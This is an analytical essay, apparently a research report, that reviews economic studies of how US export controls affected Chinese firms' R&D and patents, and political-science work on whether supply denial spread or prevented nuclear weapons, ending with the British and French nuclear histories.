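Chinese fabs are in a different position from French mills because they have lost suppliers. A French mill owner could copy a spinning jenny or hire someone who knew how to build one. An EUV machine comes from a single company, which relies on many specialised suppliers. In an interview for *Testing the infant-industry argument* (American Economic Association, 2018), Juhász cautioned against using her study to justify protection today. Multinational firms now move technology and people across borders much more easily, so countries may reach the frontier faster than France could. Chip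 controls restrict that movement, which leaves this route less open to China.

The rare earth study is most relevant to developers who use AI chips, since they can respond to scarcity by getting more from each chip, as magnet users did with rare earths. It is less relevant to chipmakers, who more closely resemble the companies that tried to open new mines and refineries.

Those companies had an easier task than China's chipmakers in one respect, because the standard they had to meet barely changed. Purified neodymium from Malaysia does the same job as China's, and it doesn't have to improve every two years to remain useful. Even so, some of the world's richest economies still depended on Chinese refining 15 years later. However, China resumed normal sales after five years, and few governments spent heavily on alternatives until the 2020s. China's government has had much stronger reasons to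 persist with chips, because the United States has repeatedly tightened its controls since 2019. The slow growth of rare earth refining outside China therefore probably understates what a determined state would build under lasting denial.

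## Statistical studies of Chinese firms under US controls

American export controls have deprived Chinese firms of inputs, as happened to manufacturers outside China in 2010, and have also removed competitors, as happened for French spinners in 1806. Economists can follow thousands of these Chinese firms through customs, tax and patent records, but their results conflict. Some studies find that controls led Chinese firms to do more research, while others find fewer patents or no change in research budgets. The results differ partly because the studies examine two kinds of control, one that stops firms from buying particular products and one that puts firms on the Entity List.

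### The rule of 2007

In June 2007 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence for certain exports to China if the exporter knew, or should have known, that the buyer would use them for military purposes. The rule covered goods that also had civilian uses, including jet engines, precision machine tools, computers, telecoms equipment and lasers, but not lithography machines. Exporters who misjudged a buyer risked fines and legal action, and smaller ones had trouble identifying Chinese companies with military ties. Many avoided any sale that looked risky.

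The department's draft of July 2006 covered 77 product categories. After public comments, officials considered how useful each product was to a military, how much of it the United States exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. They dropped 18 categories, including textile machinery, gear-cutting machines and multimeters, and controlled the remaining 59.

Liu and colleagues used the dropped products to find a comparison group. The affected firms had imported at least one of the 59 controlled products before 2007. The comparison firms had imported at least one of the 18 dropped products and none of the controlled ones. Both groups were therefore Chinese manufacturers that bought specialised goods the American government had considered controlling. The groups still differ somewhat, because officials kept the products with the clearest military value on the control list. The data cover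 about 10,000 firms between 2000 and 2013.

After 2007 the affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to the comparison group, and their imports of the same goods from all countries fell by 55.4%. Their R&D spending rose by 49.1%, their patent applications by 41.3% and their number of active inventors by 30.4%. Patent applications related to the controlled products rose by 65.1%, and those on other subjects by 41.6%. More firms reported R&D within two years, and the rise in patenting lasted until the data end in 2013. Private firms account for the increase, but the sample has too few state-owned firms to show how they responded.

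These percentages start from a low base. Before the rule, only 12% of the firms applied for a patent in a typical year. The 41.3% rise is an increase from about 0.24 applications per firm per year to 0.34, or one extra application a year for every ten firms. The R&D figure combines firms that spent more with firms that took up research for the first time. The share reporting any R&D rose by 3.6 percentage points, from 32%. When so many firms report zero, the exact percentage depends on how the researcher treats the zeros, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

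Liu and colleagues also studied Chinese suppliers that made the controlled products. Like the French spinners, these companies faced less foreign competition. Their patent applications related to the controlled products rose by 361%, again from a tiny base. A group of 100 suppliers went from about two such applications a year to about nine. Their R&D spending and their other patents did not clearly increase.

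### Weak points in the 2007 evidence

Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other comparison groups. For the first, they paired each affected firm with a comparison firm of similar size, growth, R&D and patent record. Patents still rose, but the increase in R&D spending was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The second check used a synthetic method, which gives more weight to the comparison firms whose earlier trends best matched those of the affected firms. This method needs complete records for every year, which cut the sample to about a third. The estimated increase in total patents fell by half and was no longer distinguishable from zero, but the increase in R&D spending remained. Patents related to the controlled products rose in both checks, so this is the most dependable finding.

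The firms that did the extra research shrank slightly relative to the comparison group. Their sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7%, while profits and employment showed no clear change.

The supplier result is weaker than the others. The tax invoices that show who sold to whom begin only in 2014, so Liu and colleagues had to assume that the suppliers of 2014 had been suppliers all along. The 2014 records would include a company that developed a substitute in 2010 and won a customer with it, but not one that tried and failed, so the sample is biased toward successful companies. Drawing the comparison suppliers from the same invoices removes only part of this bias, because customers had more reason to look for new suppliers of the controlled goods.

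Liu and colleagues also found an increase when they counted only inventions for which the Chinese patent office later granted a patent. This check addresses the objection that the firms may simply have copied foreign technology and patented it in China, because the law bars patents on anything already known there or abroad.

A Harvard working-paper listing describes the study by Liu and colleagues as finding "significant deterrent effects on innovation", but the paper reports the opposite, most recently in its September 2025 version.

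### Patents of firms on the Entity List

The Entity List restricts a firm much more broadly than the 2007 rule did. In practice, its licence requirement covers everything subject to US export rules, and for most Chinese firms officials presume that they will refuse a licence. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department never added more than 25 Chinese firms to the list in a year before 2018. It has since added about 140 a year on average, bringing the total to about 1,100.

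In the World Bank working paper *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found 182 of these firms in an international patent database and estimated the effect on those added to the list between 2013 and 2019. They matched each firm with others in the same sector that had a similar patent record. Firms applied for 9.9% fewer patents after they were added, or 14.0% fewer when patents that later ones cited often were given more weight. Applications to the American and European offices or under the international patent treaty fell by about 16%. Using a method that better accounts for firms being added at different dates, the estimated fall in total patents was about 24%. A later version of the paper (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025) kept the main finding.

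The firms also worked with fewer American inventors once they were on the list. Cao and colleagues split the sample by whether a firm had done so before, and their estimates imply these changes in patent applications:

| | All patents | International patents | High-tech patents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Firms that had worked with US inventors | −19% | −18% | −13% |
| Firms that had not | +56% | no clear change | +74% |

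The large increases in the second row mostly reflect firms patenting in more years than before. The firms did not clearly file more patents in the years when they filed any.

Cao and colleagues conclude that the overall decline comes from lost collaboration. This is plausible, since working with Americans gives firms knowledge they can't buy as a product. But firms with American co-inventors probably also used more American software and components, and sold more abroad. Losing any of those could also have reduced their patenting.

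The most experienced firms, those in the top 10% of their industry by accumulated patents, had almost no fall in total patent applications, compared with a fall of about 15% for the rest. If applications are a fair guide to research, the Entity List slowed research least at the firms most likely to reach the frontier. But even these firms seem to have filed fewer patents abroad.

### Research budgets and company size

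Patents follow research with a delay, so Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, measured R&D spending directly. Using the 2015 to 2022 accounts of manufacturing and information technology firms on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges, they matched firms on the Entity List with others that had similar productivity, capital, ownership and subsidies. In the first year after firms were added to the Entity List, their R&D spending did not clearly change, while their total assets fell by 6% to 7%.

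A fall in firms' assets could explain why several earlier studies found more research, because some of them measured R&D as a share of a firm's assets. Suppose a firm with assets of 1,000 spends 100 on research, a ratio of 10%. If its assets fall to 940 and its research budget stays the same, the ratio rises to 10.6% without any extra research. But Hayakawa and Yang's finding that assets fell is uncertain, because it disappeared when they used another estimation method.

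Government subsidies to the firms rose by about a quarter in the first year. The increase was clear only for firms whose licence applications faced a presumption of refusal. Firms whose applications were judged case by case built up inventories instead, perhaps to guard against stricter rules. Hayakawa and Yang suggest that both responses helped to keep research going, but they doubt that either can last. Stockpiled parts go out of date, and subsidies cost more as the list grows.

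Huawei shows why growth after a firm is put on the US Entity List proves little by itself. The company is privately held but publishes accounts. Hayakawa and Yang report that it spent 59.6 billion yuan on R&D in 2015, 101.5 billion in 2018 and 161.5 billion in 2022. Spending kept rising after Huawei was listed in 2019, but more slowly, at about 12% a year from 2018 to 2022 compared with about 19% a year from 2015 to 2018. The accounts can't show whether, without the listing, Huawei would have cut its R&D budget or used the revenue it lost to keep up the earlier pace.

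Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, studied company finances more broadly, using data from 2012 to 2024 on both private and listed companies. Averaged over five years, being added to the Entity List reduced revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%. Intangible assets, which include patents, software and licences, fell by 61%. Revenue fell fastest among electronics and computer firms. The loss of supplies could have reduced sales by making products worse or leaving orders unfilled, and some customers may have avoided firms that the US government had singled out.

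The firms cut staff more slowly than their sales fell, and their buildings and machinery showed no clear decline. Albertson and colleagues also found no clear effect on solvency. A firm that keeps its engineers and factories through a collapse in revenue can still develop substitutes later, if someone pays for the work.

The solvency result partly reflects how the sample was selected. Albertson and colleagues needed at least three years of accounts after each listing, so they could not include firms that closed or stopped reporting sooner. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese entries they examined had enough data.

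Albertson and colleagues' estimates also differ widely from those of Hayakawa and Yang, who found no clear change in firms' total income. Hayakawa and Yang followed firms for only a year or so after listing, but this explains only part of the gap, because Albertson and colleagues found that revenue fell 35% in the first year alone. Hayakawa and Yang also counted a traded company as affected if it belonged to a corporate group on the list, even when the licence requirement did not apply to that company itself, which probably made the measured damage smaller. It is fairly clear that listing reduces company size, but not by how much.

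### Studies that find more research after listing

Other studies of the Entity List suggest the opposite of the World Bank's. In *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a preliminary paper from Peking University, Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) studied firms on the list, their suppliers, and other firms that had imported the same goods from the United States. By the end of 2023, 60 firms on the list traded on Chinese stock exchanges, 46 of which were already trading when the US added them. They also identified 126 traded suppliers and used customs records to find 491 traded importers. R&D and patent applications rose in all three groups.

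Investors expected Chinese suppliers to benefit when a customer was added to the list. In the days around the announcement, these suppliers' shares did better than overall market movements would predict, while American suppliers' shares did worse. The Chinese suppliers later became more profitable.

The firms on the list were unusual from the start. They spent an average of 684 million yuan a year on R&D, compared with 199 million at other publicly traded companies, and applied for about twice as many patents. Liu, Ruan and Zheng adjust for observable differences, but fast-growing technology companies may have been about to expand their research anyway. The supplier group has a weakness similar to the one in the study of the 2007 rule. Only 74 of the 126 suppliers were certainly selling to a listed firm before it was listed, and some of the rest may have won the business because their research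 was already going well.

*The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, which covers publicly traded firms from 2017 to 2022, also finds more R&D and more patents after firms were added to the list. The increase was concentrated in firms that faced stronger competition and had higher production costs.

### Why the studies disagree

Being put on the Entity List affects a firm much more broadly than losing access to particular products. An importer affected by the 2007 rule lost certain machines or components but could still buy other American goods, sell to its usual customers and work with American inventors. A firm on the Entity List loses access to nearly all controlled American technology at once, and its partners can see that it is listed. The financial results fit this difference, with sales falling by 3.4% under the 2007 rule and revenue by 58% after an Entity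 List designation.

The firms in the two studies also differed in how much they already patented. Most of those in the 2007 study rarely patented, so one modest new product could raise their count. Before the list expanded in 2018, the firms that Cao and colleagues studied applied for an average of 81 patents a year, although half of them applied for six or fewer. A company that already does advanced research has less room to increase its effort and more to lose when foreign colleagues leave. The importers of 2007 were probably more like the firms in the lower row of the World Bank table, which had no American co-inventors and patented more after being listed.

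Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Liu and colleagues counted both invention patents and utility models, a lesser kind of patent for small technical improvements. Cao and colleagues counted only invention patents and gave separate estimates that took citations into account. A firm under pressure could file more applications while its best work declined. But these differences can't explain all of the disagreement, because granted invention patents rose in Liu's study, while the plain count of invention patents fell in Cao's.

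Fear among unlisted firms may also have blurred the comparisons, since the firms that other studies treated as unaffected may include some of the 491 importers that Liu, Ruan and Zheng identified. Hayakawa and Yang acknowledge that the dispute may have changed research at both kinds of firm. If so, their finding of no difference would be consistent with an increase at both.

Together, the studies are good evidence that losing access to a product leads importers to patent more. The evidence that firms on the Entity List shrink is stronger than the evidence that they expand or cut their research.

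### Gains further up the supply chain

Both main studies find gains among suppliers to the affected firms or fields, but they define supply differently. Liu and colleagues looked at companies that sell goods. Cao and colleagues used patent citations to trace how ideas move between fields of technology, and identified 40 narrow fields in which firms on the Entity List were especially important.

A field is upstream if patents in those 40 fields draw on its work. For example, optics is upstream of semiconductors if semiconductor patents often cite work on optics. A field where these citations' share of the total was 10 percentage points higher had about 5% more patent applications from Chinese firms. Downstream fields, which draw on the 40 fields, had a loss of similar size. The paper's conclusion swaps the two directions, but its results table and the discussion of it both match the description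 here. Liu, Ruan and Zheng cite an earlier study by Han and colleagues that found the same pattern.

The upstream gain appears in total patents but not clearly in international or high-tech ones. Unlisted Chinese firms in the 40 fields applied for about 7% fewer patents, so the controls did not simply lead other Chinese firms to do more research.

This pattern fits the two opposing effects of denial on producers and users. The rare earth study by Alfaro and co-authors found research by firms that used the missing input, and the Chinese studies also found research by firms that hoped to produce it. This suggests that progress in chips would appear earliest among makers of equipment, materials and design software. None of these studies measured China's chip output since 2019, so they don't show whether these companies then replaced foreign suppliers.

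### Patents are not capability

A patent office checks whether an invention is new and goes beyond an obvious step, but not whether the applicant can make it cheaply, in large numbers or without foreign parts. A company could hold patents on many components of a lithography machine and still be unable to build a machine that works all day in a factory. Patents also describe little of the practical skill that a fab's yield depends on.

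Firms also file patents for reasons other than having more inventions to protect. Hayakawa and Yang cite research showing that Chinese telecoms and computer companies were especially inclined to patent strategically between 2007 and 2011. In the study of the 2007 rule, the controlled products included telecoms equipment and computers, while the dropped ones were mainly machinery and measuring instruments, so a patent boom in electronics could look like an effect of the rule. Liu and colleagues still found a rise in patents when they allowed for separate industry trends in their matched sample, which reduces this concern.

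The fall in international patents after Chinese companies are added to the Entity List probably overstates their loss of ability. A company patents abroad largely to protect its sales there. If it loses foreign customers after being listed, it has less reason to pay for foreign patents, even if its laboratories are as productive as before. It may also prefer not to publish how it is replacing American technology.

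Citations help to separate important patents from trivial ones, but they take years to build up. Cao and colleagues counted the citations each patent received in its first three years, using a database that ended in early 2022. Many firms joined the list in 2019, which left little time to judge their later work. The researchers compared each patent with others from the same year and field. This adjusts for newer patents having had less time to be cited, but it can't show which of them will be cited later.

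Comparisons between firms are also weak evidence of how the controls affected the country as a whole. If Beijing responded to American controls by funding research at every chip company, affected or not, these estimates would miss the increase in research that all the companies shared.

More patents and larger research budgets are thus evidence only of effort. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research led to lasting technological progress or large gains in productivity. Their data show that the affected firms were still importing less than half as much of the controlled goods as they would have without the controls, but do not record whether the firms had learned to make the goods, bought them from a Chinese supplier or gone without.

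## Counts across countries: supply restrictions and the spread of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons allow a more direct test of whether denial creates capable states, because political scientists have listed which states considered, attempted to acquire, and acquired them. A count based on those lists includes states that tried and failed, so it largely avoids the bias of looking only at successes.

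Suppliers have also been refusing nuclear technology for long enough that the outcomes of many slow programmes are now known. In 1954 Brazil tried to buy gas centrifuges, which can make reactor fuel or weapons material, from a West German firm. The American occupation authorities refused the request, according to documents released by the National Security Archive in Washington. Brazil announced in 1987 that it had mastered the technology on its own, and it never built a weapon.

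### Seventeen attempts

The political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way compiled a widely used list of states' nuclear weapons efforts, which Way later updated. They count a state as exploring nuclear weapons if it seriously considered building them, and as pursuing them if it took an important step, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology with no other use. Acquisition usually means a first test explosion or, for a state that doesn't test, a first finished weapon.

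*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) uses Way's list to count 17 states that pursued nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2009. Seven of them (41%) succeeded: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had started earlier, which brings the number of states that have built nuclear weapons to ten. South Africa later gave up its weapons, so Knox and Squassoni (2021) counted nine nuclear-armed states.

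The success rate depends on some doubtful classifications. Scholars disagree, for example, about whether Argentina ever intended to build a weapon. When Miller used another researcher's list, the figures implied that just over half of the attempts succeeded. Neither list can show how many states never tried because they expected suppliers to refuse them.

### Does foreign help matter?

Researchers can't deny technology to states at random, so they have mostly studied assistance instead. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) examined 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. It defined "sensitive" assistance as help with nuclear weapons, the nuclear material for them, or the plants that make that material, and excluded help with ordinary reactors. Twelve states had received sensitive assistance by 2000.

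Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a state without nuclear weapons will acquire them in a given year. Sensitive assistance multiplied that chance by about eight, after adjustment for wealth, industry, military rivalries, alliances and other factors. Among the 18 states with weapons programmes, it multiplied the chance by about four. For example, if a state had a 2% chance of succeeding each year without help, it would have a 26% chance of succeeding within 15 years. If assistance raised the yearly chance to 8.8%, the chance of succeeding within 15 years would be 75%.

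These estimates are very uncertain. The published standard errors imply a range of roughly 2 to 28 for the first multiple and 1 to 17 for the second. Only nine states acquired weapons in the period, and only three (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. The result holds if any one of the three is left out, but not if any two are.

Comparing Kroenig's list of recipients with Miller's 17 programmes gives a much less striking picture.

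| | Acquired weapons | Did not acquire weapons | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Received sensitive assistance by 2000 | China, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan | Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Libya, Taiwan | 4 of 10 |
| Did not | France, India, South Africa | Argentina, Australia, South Korea, Syria | 3 of 7 |

The two success rates are almost the same. This count treats a little late help the same as years of close cooperation and ignores differences in industry. Kroenig's model adjusts for industry and accounts for when help arrived, but it uses a different list of programmes and stops before North Korea's first test in 2006. Egypt is hard to classify because Kroenig presents it as a state that failed because the Soviet Union and China refused to help, yet also lists French assistance to it in 1980. Moving Egypt to the other row would change the rates to 4 of 9 and 3 of 8.

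Suppliers also choose whom to help. In separate work, Kroenig found that they tend to assist states that share an enemy with them, and those states may want nuclear weapons especially badly. To reduce this selection bias, Kroenig compared recipients with states that had similar economies, rivalries and political systems. The estimated effect rose to about 13 times, but the comparison couldn't match states on how determined their governments were to get nuclear weapons.

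The political scientist Alexander Montgomery doubts that imports are so valuable. Montgomery argued in 2005 that states that receive help still struggle if they lack the practical knowledge that comes from long experience. Montgomery's later chapter, *Stop Helping Me*, argues that assistance can even impede a programme. A state that buys equipment it doesn't understand may spend years trying to make it work, when its engineers could have been learning on something simpler.

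The kind of help a state receives probably matters. According to Kroenig, Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the plant they had helped build was fully operational, so Pakistan received experience along with the equipment. France trained Israeli scientists at its own facilities. Israel had little more than a small research reactor in 1958 and assembled its first weapon in 1967. Libya bought designs and equipment through a Pakistani network from 1997 but never came close to a weapon.

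Even if help speeds programmes up, a refusal may not always slow one down. Most states that received no sensitive assistance never asked for any. These studies also don't measure whether states that suppliers turned away then worked harder on their own.

### Civilian reactors

Suppliers have been far more willing to sell civilian nuclear technology. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or providing reactors, makes a state more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. The data cover more than 2,000 cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Fuhrmann cited Iran, which used a research reactor for secret weapons-related experiments between 1988 and 1992.

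Kroenig found nearly the opposite. States that had received help with a research or power reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, though the result was statistically clear in only some versions of the model.

Miller looked only at power reactors, comparing states that were building or running them with states that weren't. Between 1954 and 2000, states with power reactors had a 0.51% chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, compared with 0.20% for the others. These percentages are based on only about four and 11 new programmes, respectively. After adjusting for wealth and industry, the odds were 1.4 times as high for states with power reactors, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference. Industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold. Power reactors also made little difference to whether a weapons programme succeeded. Among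 states with programmes, four of the nine with power reactors acquired weapons, as did three of the eight without.

One reason for the disagreement with Fuhrmann is that signing an agreement is different from building a reactor. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began construction. An agreement may therefore sometimes signal that a government is already interested in nuclear technology, for whatever purpose.

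Miller argues that the link is weak because civilian programmes make states easier to watch and punish. In declassified assessments, American intelligence agencies underestimated the progress of weapons programmes 15% of the time for states with power reactors and 52% of the time for states without them. Among states pursuing weapons, those with nuclear energy programmes were also more than three times as likely to be under American sanctions. Most power reactors need fuel that only a few countries make, so a cut-off could leave a state short of electricity.

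Refusing civilian technology could therefore backfire even without spurring domestic innovation. The refused state would have a weaker technical base, but suppliers would know less about its activities and have less to threaten it with. *Supply to Deny*, published in the *Journal of Global Security Studies*, likewise argues that research on the dangers of nuclear assistance has drawn attention away from how nuclear supply helps prevent proliferation.

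### States that managed alone

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) is the most direct challenge to supply controls. Kemp, a nuclear scientist and former State Department adviser, studied the history of centrifuges in 20 countries and concluded that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that suppliers can control. *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* (Jenkins) reports that 13 of the 20 had no outside help, while Nextgov (2014) reports that 14 countries succeeded with minimal technical and human resources.

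In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp explained that technology was once a barrier, but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The basic machine stayed the same while ordinary manufacturing improved, so a basic centrifuge is a fixed threshold of the kind described earlier. Kemp still sees some use in controls. As Jenkins explains, they can force a state to develop the technology itself, spend time on problems that a supplier would have solved, and settle for less efficient machines.

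Most of the countries that built centrifuges independently, including Italy and Sweden, never went on to build nuclear weapons. Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea, which were among the states that caused most concern, could not make centrifuges unaided and turned to illicit or questionable purchases abroad, according to *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation held by the US Department of Energy. Controls may have mattered more for poorer states that wanted weapons than for rich industrial states that didn't.

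### Why later programmes took longer

Later nuclear weapons programmes took longer to succeed than earlier ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the technology had become easier. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans counted seven states that launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970, all of which succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that started later had succeeded by then, and they took about 17 years. Hymans's definition is narrower than Way's, whose list includes early attempts that failed, such as Australia's.

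Suppliers tightened their controls during the same period. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group a few years later. But Hymans argues that bad management was the main cause of delay. Many later programmes were in states whose leaders interfered with technical work, set unrealistic deadlines and rewarded loyalty over competence. Scientists in such programmes are less free to admit mistakes, and some of the best leave.

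The dates fit both explanations, and the two causes may have reinforced each other. Kemp told MIT News that technical barriers can make a state's internal weaknesses worse. A well-run laboratory that can't buy a part may learn to make it, while a badly run one may buy the wrong part from a smuggler and hide the problem from its minister.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer compared two such failures, Iraq and Libya, in *Unclear Physics* (2016). Both had oil money and ambitious dictators but weak state institutions. Libya's were weaker because Muammar Gaddafi had deliberately dismantled much of the state's administration. Libya pursued nuclear weapons on and off for three decades before giving up in 2003. Foreign sellers eventually supplied much of what it wanted, but Libya had too few skilled people to use it.

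Iraq got much further. In 1981 Israel bombed its French-supplied reactor at Osirak. Braut-Hegghammer argued in a 2011 article that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme but also forced Iraq to take a harder and slower route. According to Kroenig, Iraq spent billions of dollars over the next decade and tried several methods without success. By the 1991 Gulf War it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon, and inspectors dismantled the programme after Iraq's defeat.

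Bombing a reactor is much harsher than refusing to sell one, but Iraq's response combined the two effects that denial can have, because Iraq tried harder to build a weapon and still took longer. The delay was decisive only because Iraq invaded Kuwait before it had a weapon.

### Threats, alliances and the treaty's bargain

Suppliers have rarely relied on refusal alone. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, had weapons programmes in the 1970s and tried to import sensitive nuclear plants. The United States worked to block the sales, but it also threatened to stop supplying their power stations and raised the possibility of withdrawing aid and military protection. Canada told South Korea that it might lose access to Canadian reactors. Both states gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

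At a 1977 meeting described by Miller, most Taiwanese officials said that Taiwan had to accept the American demands, because nuclear power would soon provide half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. In terms of Clayton and colleagues' model, Taiwan stood to lose much more by refusing the demands than by accepting them. The United States had this leverage because it had been selling Taiwan civilian technology. A supplier that had already refused to sell Taiwan anything would have had no fuel to cut off.

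Sweden became dependent in a similar way. It had planned to make weapons material in its own power reactors, but American reactor technology and cheap fuel made more commercial sense. The United States kept the fuel price low to encourage countries to choose American technology and fuel, which came with inspections.

Threats work less well against a state that depends less on the supplier or expects it to back down. In *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller (2014) concluded that a credible threat of sanctions can stop an existing programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. The United States imposed sanctions on Pakistan in the late 1970s but waived them when it had other priorities. South Africa's leaders doubted that ending their programme would bring relief from sanctions, because the sanctions were also a response to apartheid.

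Alliances reduce the desire for nuclear weapons. Kroenig's estimates imply that a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state cuts the yearly chance of acquiring them by about 80%, though the evidence is statistically weak. A refusal to supply an ally might therefore appear to have stopped it from getting weapons when the main reason was its confidence in its protector.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty further complicates the comparison because it exchanges access for restraint. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to make or receive them and to accept international inspections (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Kroenig found that members were less likely to acquire weapons, but states that don't want weapons also have less reason to stay out of the treaty. Most of the theories reviewed in a memo for the Stanton Foundation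 (2016) treat the treaty as marginal or irrelevant.

The bargain also limits how much suppliers can restrict exports. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the leading exporters to stop selling the most sensitive civilian plants to any state that didn't already have them. The proposal failed for lack of consensus, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017).

### How many nuclear states did denial create or prevent?

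In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that as many as 25 new states might acquire nuclear weapons within a decade. Knox and Squassoni recount that a US Defense Department memo that year predicted eight new nuclear states, for a total of 12. By 1973 only China and Israel had joined the original four. This gap between forecast and outcome is too large to attribute to denial. The forecasts may have been wrong, and the same memo listed cost, lack of military need and moral pressure among the things that might hold states back.

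Going through the states one by one gives a better estimate. Denial created a nuclear-armed state only if suppliers refused that state something important and it would probably have stayed unarmed had they agreed. Four of the ten states that acquired weapons received sensitive foreign assistance, which makes them poor candidates. The United States was first, and the Soviet Union had an obvious reason to match it. That leaves Britain, France, India and South Africa. The cross-country statistics can't show what those four would have done with more help, but each had reasons to want weapons that had little to do with suppliers' refusals. A plausible estimate is that denial created between zero and two nuclear-armed states.

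The evidence that denial prevented new nuclear-armed states is somewhat stronger. Without refusals and the threats that accompanied them, South Korea and Taiwan would have had a much better chance of building weapons. Egypt looked for help but didn't get enough. Libya spent decades without a capable partner, though it might have failed even with one. Denial may have helped delay Iraq's programme until war ended it. Denial therefore plausibly helped prevent two to five more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. For most of them, refusal was only part of the reason, and for South Korea and Taiwan it may not have been the main part.

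The balance looks less favourable if the count includes states that could build a weapon but haven't. At least a dozen countries developed centrifuges largely on their own, and some might have bought them if suppliers had agreed to sell. Denial may have pushed a few of these countries to develop an independent capability sooner, although Kemp's count doesn't show how many. The small-club premise is about capability, so this larger group is the closer comparison. Most of its members have stayed unarmed because their governments preferred good relations and security ties to a weapon they could probably have built.

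## Nuclear case histories: France and India, with Britain and China for comparison

Britain, France and India were three of the four states that denial might have pushed into building nuclear weapons. Declassified documents show what their officials wanted before suppliers refused them anything. China is a useful comparison because its supplier stopped helping halfway through the programme.

| State | Supplier's refusal | Decision to build a bomb | First test | Years from refusal | Years from decision |
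|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Britain | August 1946 | January 1947 | October 1952 | 6 | 6 |
| France | August 1946 | 1954 to 1956 | February 1960 | 13.5 | 3 to 5 |
| China | June 1959 | January 1955 | October 1964 | 5 | 10 |
| India | After the test | 1972 | May 1974 | – | 2 |

France took longer than China to build a bomb after being refused help, but less time after its government decided to build one. France had no plan to build a bomb when the United States stopped sharing atomic knowledge, so much of its 13.5 years passed before anyone tried. The time from refusal to first product can't be measured for India's bomb, because suppliers cut India off in response to its test.

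### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Britain

British scientists concluded in 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible, and about 20 of them later worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. In 1944 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that their countries would keep cooperating after the war. Most members of Congress didn't know about this agreement when they passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946. The Act barred American officials from sharing atomic information with any other country, including allies, until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards would prevent its military use.

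So Britain lost its partner after British scientists had learned much of what they needed, and it tested a bomb six years later. Ministers had approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, eight months before the Act, so the Act can't have started the programme. Ministers also cared about Britain's status. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin argued in October 1946 that Britain needed a bomb "with a bloody Union Jack on top of it".

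Denial may still have ruled out a smaller British programme. In 1949 Britain and the United States discussed a deal in which Britain would have received some American-made bombs and limited its own production. The talks collapsed in early 1950 after British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union.

Congress relaxed the law in 1958, allowing help with weapons for allies that had already made substantial progress on their own, which in practice meant Britain. The change rewarded Britain for building the weapons that the original law was meant to keep from it. Britain has relied heavily on American help ever since, and its submarines carry American missiles.

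### France's road to its first test

Before the war, France had one of the world's leading teams in nuclear physics, under Frédéric Joliot-Curie. Several of its members escaped to Britain in 1940 and later worked on a British-Canadian reactor project in Montreal. American officials kept them away from bomb design, so France learned less than Britain before the cut-off, but the scientists came home knowing how to build a reactor and extract plutonium. The French government created an atomic energy commission, the CEA, in October 1945, and its scientists started a small reactor three years later.

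In July 1952 the French parliament voted 38 billion francs for a five-year atomic plan that included plutonium-producing reactors at Marcoule in southern France, according to Theatrum Belli's *5 février 1956 la France posait les fondements de sa souveraineté nucléaire*. No cabinet had yet asked for a weapon. NonProArchive's *French Nuclear Weapons Program* (1964) dates the turn towards weapons to 1954 and attributes it to the discovery of large uranium deposits. In the same year, France lost the battle of Dien Bien Phu in Indochina and its allies agreed to let West Germany rearm. In December 1954 Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France let secret preparatory work begin, though historians disagree about how firm a decision this was.

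The Suez crisis convinced most French politicians that France should build nuclear weapons. In late 1956 Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt, which had nationalised the Suez Canal. The Soviet Union made nuclear threats, and the United States pressed its allies to withdraw. On 30 November the CEA and the defence ministry divided up the work of preparing a nuclear test, as The EurAsian Times recounts. Three weeks later, the U.S. Embassy in Paris' *Memorandum for Gerard Smith* (1956) reported that the French defence minister had told the ambassador of a new unanimity among almost all significant political groups in favour of producing nuclear weapons.

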